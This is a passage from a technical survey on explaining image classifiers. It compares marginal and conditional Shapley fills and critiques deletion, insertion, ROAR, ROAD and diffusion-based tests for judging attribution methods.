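Their clearest experiment used 10,000 artificial data points, each with 20 numbers. In a normal point, all 20 numbers are noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% that are outliers, the first five numbers are readings of the opposite value. A program detected the outliers with perfect accuracy, and a correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five numbers highest. Explanations using marginal values failed to rank them highest for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds when there was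 the most. Those using conditional values failed far less often. Marginal values did worse because mixing two normal points often creates an outlier.

This test suits conditional values unusually well, because the program's task was to detect broken correlations, which marginal fills create. Most image classifiers have no class for spliced pictures, though "jigsaw puzzle" came close to being one when Agarwal and Nguyen filled superpixels with grey.

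For handwritten digits, Frye and colleagues measured how well $v(S)$ predicted the classifier's output for the complete picture. The average squared error was 0.045 with marginal fills, 0.026 with a generative model and 0.012 with a surrogate model. Because the conditional average minimises this error by definition, the error measures how well each method approximates that average, but not whether the average is the right target.

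Premise 2 is the most contentious, because it holds only while the data stay the same. If $f$ and $g$ later receive pictures of birds with folded wings, $f$ still works and $g$ fails. A developer choosing between them would want to know that in advance.

In a second experiment, two networks predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They agreed for 98.5% of people, but the second had learned not to react to the entry for sex. Its marginal value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. The marginal value is the right one for finding out whether changing that entry would change the prediction, but it would mislead someone asking whether men and women still get different predictions, because other entries can reveal a person's sex.

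Premise 4 requires drawing from the conditional distribution, which is difficult. Sundararajan and Najmi examined the obvious method of averaging over all training examples that share the visible values. If every value in the input is unique, the only match is the input itself, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and averaging over orderings gives every feature the same Shapley value. Superpixels from photographs are practically always unique, so this method would give every superpixel the same attribution regardless of the classifier.

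The method therefore needs a model of which other images count as similar, and the explanation depends on that model. Using a surrogate does not avoid this problem. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* proves that the surrogate with the lowest possible training error reproduces the same useless averages over exact matches. Surrogates work only because their training stops before they memorise the data. The paper also shows that even exact conditional values can depend on rare inputs, because every image that contains an unusual visible part is also unusual.

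### The case for intervening on the inputs

Janzing and colleagues start from the classifier as a piece of software:

1. The explanation is about what causes the program's output, and the causes are its inputs.
2. To measure the effect of a cause, one has to set it to a value and leave everything else alone. Merely observing that it has this value is different, because the observation also carries information about the other causes.
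3. Setting one input of a program does not change the others, so the others should keep their usual joint distribution. This gives the marginal version.
4. An input that the program ignores should get no credit.

Premise 2 comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, which writes $do(X_S = x_S)$ for setting a value. Pasting a wing into an image file does not add a beak, even though observing a wing in a photograph tells us that there is also a beak. Only the relation between the file and the output matters here, so the fact that wings and beaks grow together in real birds makes no difference.

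Janzing and colleagues also argue, against the usual view, that Kernel SHAP should be defined with marginal averages. Lundberg and Lee defined it with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues warn against "improving" the software with better estimates of the conditional average.

Premise 4 fails for conditional values, as the wing's 0.25 under $f$ shows. It also fails on real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, yet the other seven got non-zero conditional values. They warn that such an explanation could make people think a model uses a feature its developers deliberately left out.

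Janzing and colleagues' own experiments are less informative. They used linear models and took $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the true attribution of a feature with coefficient $\alpha_j$. Marginal values came much closer to it than conditional values did, but for a linear model that expression is the marginal Shapley value, so conditional values could not have been more accurate.

Defenders of conditional values can question what it means for $f$ to ignore an input. Formally, $f$ ignores the wing if changing the wing never changes the output, whatever the rest of the picture contains. When the beak and wing always occur together, this can't be tested on real images. The statement that $f$ depends only on the beak is then true of the program but has no consequences for any image in the collection. Much of the dispute is about whether an explanation should report such facts.

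Images raise a further difficulty for premise 3. In a table, someone can change a person's age without touching the other columns. In an image, replacing a superpixel also adds an edge, which may affect the network's output. The marginal value correctly measures the effect of replacing those pixels, but this is not quite the effect of removing the wing.

The causal argument is still current: *cc-Shapley* (2026) holds that measuring the importance of several features together needs causal context.

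### Letting the purpose decide

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data. Marginal values are true to the model, and conditional values are true to the data.

Their example for the model is a bank that refuses a loan. They trained a linear model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed because the model was linear, but in practice an applicant still gains nothing by changing something that the bank's model ignores.

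Their example of explaining the data is a search for genes that influence a drug's effect. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. The model they trained tended to pick a few genes from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional values spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. For images, the equivalent would be a radiologist who uses the network only as a tool to learn which parts of a scan carry signs of a disease.

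Even here, Chen and colleagues found that marginal values worked about as well as conditional values when they trained a second kind of model, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. They conclude that being true to the model is the better choice for most explanations, because most users want to understand the model.

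*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws the more radical conclusion that Shapley values generally fail as measures of importance, and advises against them outside narrow settings. Chen and colleagues reply that both versions are meaningful when used for the right purpose. Giving up Shapley values would not avoid the choice of fill, because LIME's linear fit depends on it too.

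Chen and colleagues also suggest describing the input by independent factors, for which the two versions agree. The latent variables of a normalizing flow are independent by design, but a single variable rarely corresponds to a region a user could point to. POMELO changes these variables but reports the result by superpixel, which reintroduces the correlations.

### Attempts at a middle course

*Threading the Needle* proposes multiplying each output by the probability density $p$ of the altered picture:

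$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, r_{\bar S}).$$

Outputs for implausible pictures then have little effect on the explanation. The density is also easier to estimate than the conditional distribution. Training a network to estimate the density for 50 ImageNet classes took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate model. In a picture of an alligator, the density-based method highlighted mainly the head, while fixed and conditional fills highlighted the whole animal.

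The drawback is that the result explains the product of $f$ and $p$. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives an extreme example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal inputs, and let $f(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}$. The density $p$ is proportional to $e^{-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2}$, so the product is proportional to $e^{-x_2^2/2}$. Since $x_1$ cancels out, all the credit goes to $x_2$, which $f$ ignores. The alligator's head may likewise stand out because covering it makes the picture less plausible.

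Their own method, ManifoldShap, uses marginal fills but discards every altered picture outside a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of plausible ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal{Z}\big].$$

In one test, the model used only the first of two inputs whose correlation was 0.85. Conditional values ranked the unused input as more important for over 30% of data points, ManifoldShap for 4% and marginal values for none. Taufiq and colleagues then changed the model only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. After this change, marginal values ranked the unused input as more important for more than half of the points, and ManifoldShap for about 10%.

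The size of $\mathcal{Z}$ controls the compromise. In the beak and wing example with 90% agreement, 5% of all images have a beak but no wing and 5% have a wing but no beak. If $\mathcal{Z}$ includes these images, ManifoldShap discards nothing and gives $f$ the marginal values, 0.5 and 0. If $\mathcal{Z}$ excludes them, only matching pairs remain and the values are 0.25 each, and no setting gives values in between.

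Taufiq and colleagues tested their method on artificial and tabular data. Nearly every mixture of two photographs would fall outside $\mathcal{Z}$, so the method would have few samples left to average.

### Choosing a fill for the task

For debugging, the developer wants to know which regions this classifier responds to, even in unusual pictures. Superimposed photographs suit this best because they separate parts that normally occur together. They would show, for example, that $f$ and $g$ differ. Fixed fills need less computation and are adequate for a first look, provided the developer tries several very different ones. If a region scores highly with grey, blur and other photographs, its score is unlikely to be due to the fill.

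Finding spurious cues takes two steps, listing candidates and confirming them, and the best fill differs between them. A conditional fill, like POMELO's portraits, helps to list candidates but cannot confirm them, because it keeps correlated parts such as the wolves and the snow together. To confirm a candidate, the developer has to separate these parts, for instance by pasting a wolf into a generated meadow. Such a picture can be perfectly realistic even though the training data contain nothing like it. Sometimes the dataset already contains images that break the correlation, and no fill is needed. If beak and wing agree in 90% of images, running both classifiers on the real images that show only one of the two would tell $f$ from $g$.

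A conditional fill is the natural choice for describing normal use, such as which parts of a typical scan largely determine the network's answer. The report should then say that a high score means the region is informative about the output, not necessarily that the network uses it. It should also name the data, because a new scanner may break a correlation that held in all the earlier scans, and two networks with identical conditional explanations could then start to give different diagnoses.

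## Testing explanations when the test also alters the image

The usual way to check an explanation is to remove the regions it ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's output falls. The test has to fill the removed regions with something, so its result depends on the choice of fill, just as the explanation does.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test works as follows:

1. It ranks the superpixels by attribution.
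2. It replaces the highest-ranked one with a fill and records the probability of the class.
3. It continues down the ranking until the whole picture is fill.
4. It averages the recorded probabilities.

A low average is good, because it means that the probability fell early. An insertion test starts with a picture that is all fill and restores the superpixels in the same order, so a high average is good. If $N$ is the set of all $d$ superpixels and $S_k$ contains the $k$ highest-ranked ones, the two scores are

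$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} v(N \setminus S_k), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} v(S_k).$$

Here $v$ is the same function that LIME and the Shapley value use to calculate their attributions. Some tests remove the least important regions first. With the same fill, they produce the same images as the insertion test in reverse order, so the average is the same.

Suppose a classifier recognises a black cat on a sofa with probability 0.9. Explanation A ranks the cat's body first and its face second, and explanation B ranks the face first and the body second. Both put the sofa last. With invented outputs, a deletion test could go like this:

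| Removed so far | A, black fill | B, black fill | A, white fill | B, white fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First region | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| First two regions | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Average* | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

B does better with the black fill, and A does better with the white one. A black patch over a black body changes the image little, so a program that hides one region at a time in black would rate the face as more important and produce B. The same program with a white fill would produce A, so each explanation does better when the test uses the fill that would have produced it.

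For a classifier whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values, this always happens. The output with the set $S$ visible is then $c + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j$, where $c$ is the output with everything hidden and $\beta_j$ is the attribution that LIME and the Shapley value return for that fill. A region in position $p_j$ of the ranking is still visible in $p_j$ of the test's pictures, so

$$\mathrm{Del} = c + \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{j=1}^{d} p_j\, \beta_j .$$

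This is smallest when the largest $\beta_j$ comes first. No ranking can therefore beat the one calculated with the test's own fill.

Ademi and colleagues found the same pattern in their hair-colour tests with a neural network, where each method tended to do best when the test used its own fill. They used black, grey, mean-colour, blurred and inpainted fills and removed up to half of the pixels. Because LIME gives all pixels in a superpixel the same score, they repeated each test ten times, putting tied pixels in random order. They argued for inpainting as the test's fill because it captures interactions between features, but inpainting is also the fill closest to their own method. It has a further drawback in the insertion test, where the inpainting model has to generate nearly the whole starting image.

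Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured the size of this advantage. They calculated Shapley values with four fills and tested each explanation with all four, using the insertion score minus the deletion score. The table shows how far each explanation fell behind the one with the matching fill:

| Fill in the test | Dataset's mean colour | Random training photograph | A colour from the picture | Surrounding pixels |
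|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's mean colour | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Random training photograph | 0.065 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| A colour from the picture | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Surrounding pixels | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0 |

The matching fill scored best in three of the four comparisons and was practically tied in the fourth. In the surrounding-pixels test, Shapley explanations scored from 0.40 to 0.47, while the best other method scored 0.35. The 



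choice of fill therefore had too small an effect to hide the difference between Shapley values and, for example, a gradient-based method, but the effect is large enough to decide a comparison between two fills.

An explainer can also score well by searching for whatever lowers the classifier's output. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that methods which try out masks and follow the classifier's scores lead on deletion and insertion tests. This is unsurprising, because these methods search with nearly the same measurement that the tests use. If the search exploits a quirk of the fill, that will also improve its test results.

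### Retraining after every removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with out-of-distribution images. It removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every image in the dataset, trains a new classifier on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. Because the new classifier was trained on damaged images, they are no longer out of distribution. If accuracy falls a long way, the removed pixels must have contained information needed for the task. Surprisingly, many popular methods did no better than random rankings.

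Much of this seems to come from the test itself, because removed pixels leave an outline that a new classifier can learn to use. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, the test removes it, and the retrained classifier still gets the right answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy does not fall, so the good explanation gets a bad score. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

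The retrained classifier can also use evidence that the original ignored. If ROAR were applied to the wolf classifier that relied on snow, a correct explanation would identify the snow, and ROAR would remove it. The new classifier would learn to recognise the animals instead and remain accurate, so the explanation would fail the test despite being correct.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues show a third problem, with negative attributions, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. A region can be evidence for the correct class and still lower its probability, if it is stronger evidence for another class. Suppose a classifier's raw scores with a bird's wing hidden are 3 for "kite" and 0 for "eagle", which gives "kite" a probability of 0.95. If the wing adds 1 to the score for "kite" and 2 to the score for "eagle", the probability of "kite" falls to 0.88. The wing therefore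 gets a negative attribution, so ROAR removes it last, and the new classifier can learn to recognise kites by the wing.

Cai and colleagues therefore keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest. They also adjust only the classifier's last layer, which preserves more of the original classifier and is about 100 times faster with a tenth of the data and training rounds. On three small datasets, all three gradient-based methods they tried scored worse than random under ROAR when 90% of the pixels were removed. Under the new test, one of these methods, Integrated Gradients, consistently ranked first.

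Cai and colleagues count this as a success because theory favours Integrated Gradients, but a test should not have to assume which method is best. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients did well for ResNet-50 but hardly better than random for a transformer. Cai and colleagues offer plausible reasons why the method might fail on the transformer, but one cannot tell from the scores alone whether the explanation or the test was at fault.

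### Making the removed pixels harder to spot

Rong and colleagues tried to hide the outline of the removed pixels instead. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the direct neighbours 1/6 each and the diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbours are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a classifier cannot recognise the averages. A network trained to find the filled pixels made almost no mistakes when the fill was a constant colour, and many more with ROAD's fill.

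They ranked eight explanation methods in different ways and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
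| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining hardly changed the ranking any more, ROAD leaves it out. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

Two versions of a test can share an error, so their agreement does not show that either is right. Filling removed pixels with an average of their neighbours also suits scattered pixels better than superpixels, because in a large hole it produces a smooth blend of the edge colours that resembles an out-of-focus patch. Cai and colleagues add that an attribution is relative to the fill used to calculate it, so a test with a different fill partly measures something else.

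### Classifiers trained to accept deletions

Another option is to train the classifier once, with deletions chosen independently of any explanation. The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), from 2024, trains a classifier on pictures with one patch missing. It then deletes one patch at a time and checks whether the patches whose deletion lowers the output most also have the highest attributions. The position of the missing patch in training is unrelated to the picture's content, so the patch's outline contains no information about the class. F-Fidelity similarly fine-tunes the classifier on randomly masked images.

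Such a test measures how well a method explains the prepared classifier, which, like any classifier retrained on masked pictures, may differ from the one in use. Deleting only one patch also misses redundant evidence. If either of a dog's ears is enough for the classifier, deleting one doesn't change the output, and an explanation that credits both ears gets a lower score.

### Combining both orders of removal

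Blücher and colleagues kept the classifier and examined the tests. They combined five fills, four numbers of superpixels and two ResNet-50 networks into 40 versions of the test, and used each version to rank the same explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing the most important regions first gave 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least important first gave 23. A researcher could therefore probably find a version that ranks a preferred method first.

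They explain much of the disagreement by the score $R$ of a random ranking, which is the average class probability as superpixels are removed in random order. An explanation can improve on random by at most $R$ in the deletion test, because the probability cannot fall below 0, and by at most $1-R$ in the insertion test, because it cannot exceed 1. With a crude fill that ruins the prediction at once, $R$ might be 0.1, so a good explanation can beat a random one by at most 0.1 in the deletion test but by up to 0.9 in the insertion test. With a realistic fill, $R$ is high, so the deletion test has more room to separate good explanations from random ones.

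Adding the two improvements removes $R$:

$$(R - \mathrm{Del}) + (\mathrm{Ins} - R) = \mathrm{Ins} - \mathrm{Del}.$$

Pihlgren and Främling used this symmetric score to compare segmentations. It reduced the number of different rankings to 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. For one gradient-based method, the variance of the score across the 40 versions fell from at least 0.011 to 0.0005.

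However, the symmetric score does not remove the advantage of a matching fill, which still appears in the table of Shapley values above, where that score is used. Blücher and colleagues also treat a high $R$ as a sign that a fill is reliable, but $R$ is also high when a fill fails to remove the evidence. There is a hint of this in their results. With simple fills, $R$ was higher for whole-object segments from Segment Anything than for squares, probably in part because the outlines of those segments reveal the objects.

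### Rebuilding the picture with a diffusion model

Zhu uses a diffusion model for the test's fill. *IBO* had done this for microscope images of tissue in 2024. The new test, FUD, removes the least important pixels first and tracks the classifier's confidence in the original class:

1. It keeps the highest-ranked pixels and fills the rest with noise.
2. The diffusion model removes some of the noise, and the program copies the kept pixels back in. This repeats for 100 steps.
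3. During part of the process, the program also changes the new pixels in the direction that lowers the original class's probability, so that the fill does not add new evidence for it.

A detector tried to tell the resulting pictures from real photographs. The scores below are the probability that it finds an altered picture more suspicious than a real one, so 0.5 means that it is guessing:

| Test | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
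|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion and insertion | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| IDSDS | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| ROAD | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| FUD | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The comparison puts IDSDS at a disadvantage because IDSDS is meant for a classifier that has trained on its deletions. For ResNet-50, ROAD's simple averages achieved nearly 90% of FUD's improvement. FUD takes about 4 seconds per explanation for each image, so testing eleven methods on 1,000 images takes about 12 hours.

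The output also fell more steadily with FUD. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, a measure of how consistently it fell rose from 0.22 to 0.69, where 1 means it fell at every step. Zhu takes this as evidence that the test is more reliable, but a steady fall is not always correct. If a classifier relies on a single small region, its output should stay high until that region disappears and then drop suddenly.

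FUD changed the order of the eleven methods considerably. One method came first in the insertion test but tenth with FUD, and another came ninth in the deletion test but first with FUD. The experiment doesn't show which order is right, and the table of scores has no random ranking for comparison.

Step 3 is the weakest part of the design. It uses the gradients of the classifier under test, and changes that follow them can lower a prediction without removing anything a person would recognise as evidence. This risk depends on when the step runs, and the paper is inconsistent about that. An appendix puts it in the last 5% of the process, when a diffusion model has usually fixed what the picture shows and can change only fine detail, but the main text describes an earlier start.

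Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, rely entirely on tiny changes calculated to mislead the classifier as much as possible. They make a copy of the picture with these changes, then replace the selected pixels with those of the copy. The picture looks almost the same, with no patches or outlines. On images, and in all five of their audio and brain-signal settings, this test picked a different explanation method as the most faithful than tests using zeros or a ROAD-style fill. But the object is still in the picture, so the test finds the pixels where the classifier is easiest to fool, which need not be the pixels it normally relies on.

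### Human annotations and synthetic pictures

Some tests avoid removing parts of the image by comparing the explanation with a region that a person has marked. They measure plausibility, which is how well the explanation matches what people expect, and not faithfulness, which is whether it matches what the classifier does. A correct explanation of the wolf classifier marks the snow, so it would not overlap an outline of the wolf, while a program that marked the animal in every photograph would score perfectly without running the classifier.

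This can happen with real methods too. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues describe earlier experiments that replaced a network's weights with random ones and found that several popular methods still produced similar-looking maps. Such a map follows the edges in the picture and may fit the object well.

With synthetic images, researchers can find out which regions a classifier uses. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built a collection of artificial birds from which a program can remove single parts, such as the beak. The program redraws the bird without the part, so there is no hole to fill, and the change in the classifier's output shows how much the part mattered. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses a controlled setting in which the features that count for and against an output are known. It measures what share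 of the area highlighted by an explanation is correct and what share of the correct area is highlighted.

These tests can reveal clear errors, such as credit for a part that the classifier doesn't use. But drawing a bird without a beak still involves a choice about what absence means. In the example where the beak and wing always occur together, redrawing the bird without its wing would not affect the classifier that uses only the beak. By this test the wing deserves no credit, which favors marginal Shapley values over conditional ones. The artificial birds are also simpler than photographs, so a good result on them may not carry over to photographs. For example, an inpainting model may fill a plain background perfectly but fail on a forest.

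### What stability and realism leave out

A stable explanation changes little when one repeats the calculation or slightly alters the picture. Instability is a good reason to distrust an explanation, because two contradictory rankings cannot both be right. Stability is much weaker evidence that an explanation is right, since a program that gave every region the same score would be perfectly stable.

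Mean colour was by far the most stable fill on the portraits, perhaps only because it barely changes the output. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) supports this suspicion. It compares mean colour with six single colours and a random colour for each superpixel. Mean colour hid less from the classifier than any single colour, and the difference grew with the number of superpixels.

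Kowsar and colleagues tested eleven explanation methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets and found that faithfulness and stability often diverged. For one transformer, two methods tied in average rank across six measures, although one was nearly three times as sensitive to small changes in the image.

Realism scores such as the Fréchet inception distance have a similar gap, because a fill can score well by redrawing the hidden object. The same is true of several scores that Zhu reports, which compare the altered picture with the original pixel by pixel. A realism score is therefore informative only together with a measure of removal, such as how often the classifier still recognises an object that the fill has completely covered.

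### Why scores from different pictures are hard to compare

A deletion score depends on the photograph as well as the explanation, and a lower score is meant to indicate a better explanation. Suppose a large dog fills one picture and a small bird sits in another. Removing superpixels at random gives an average probability of 0.70 for the dog and 0.20 for the bird, while removing them in the order the explanations rank them gives 0.50 and 0.15. The bird's explanation has the lower score, but the dog's improved more on random removal, by 0.20 out of a possible 0.70 (29%) compared with 0.05 out of 0.20 (25%).

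The starting probability matters too, as does the number of superpixels, which differs between photographs with algorithms such as quickshift. An average over many photographs can therefore depend mostly on those where the output can fall furthest. Kowsar and colleagues average ranks to avoid the different scales of their six measures, but a lead of 0.001 then counts as much as a lead of 0.3. Comparing the scores of two explanations on each photograph and then averaging the differences preserves the size of the lead and gives both explanations the same starting point.

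### Controls for a fair comparison

A test of whether one fill gives better explanations than another should keep everything else the same, including the classifier, the superpixels, the masks and the number of samples. Keeping the superpixels fixed matters most. In Pihlgren and Främling's tests, switching from a grid to SLIC changed LIME's score more than replacing its formula did.

The test should use several fills, including at least one that no explainer used. In Blücher and colleagues' table, explanations made with the dataset's mean colour and with surrounding pixels each scored better when the test used their own fill. When the test used random training photographs, mean colour was ahead by 0.007, which could easily be chance with a small sample. When it used a colour from the picture, mean colour was ahead by 0.029, but that test also covers regions with flat colours, so it is not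 quite neutral, because a fill can favour an explainer that uses a similar one. Some researchers already report more than one fill. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), for example, gives results for a mean-colour fill and for ROAD, with ROAD in both orders of removal.

A random ranking should go through the same test as the explanation's ranking. For text classifiers, *ICE* (2026) compares the words an explanation selects with equally many random words, altered in the same way, and reports confidence intervals. In images, scattered holes can do more damage than covering the object, as in Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiment with black squares. A fairer control would remove a random group of neighbouring superpixels with the same total area as those the explanation selects.

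The random ranking also checks the test itself. Blücher and colleagues found that with the crudest fills it beat established methods in both orders of removal, so those methods' scores mean very little with such fills. This check has to use the random ranking's score. Hsieh and colleagues instead use the difference between removing the top and the bottom of a random ranking, and take a value near zero as a sign that the fill is unbiased. But both are random sets of pixels, so the expected difference is zero for every fill, including black squares.
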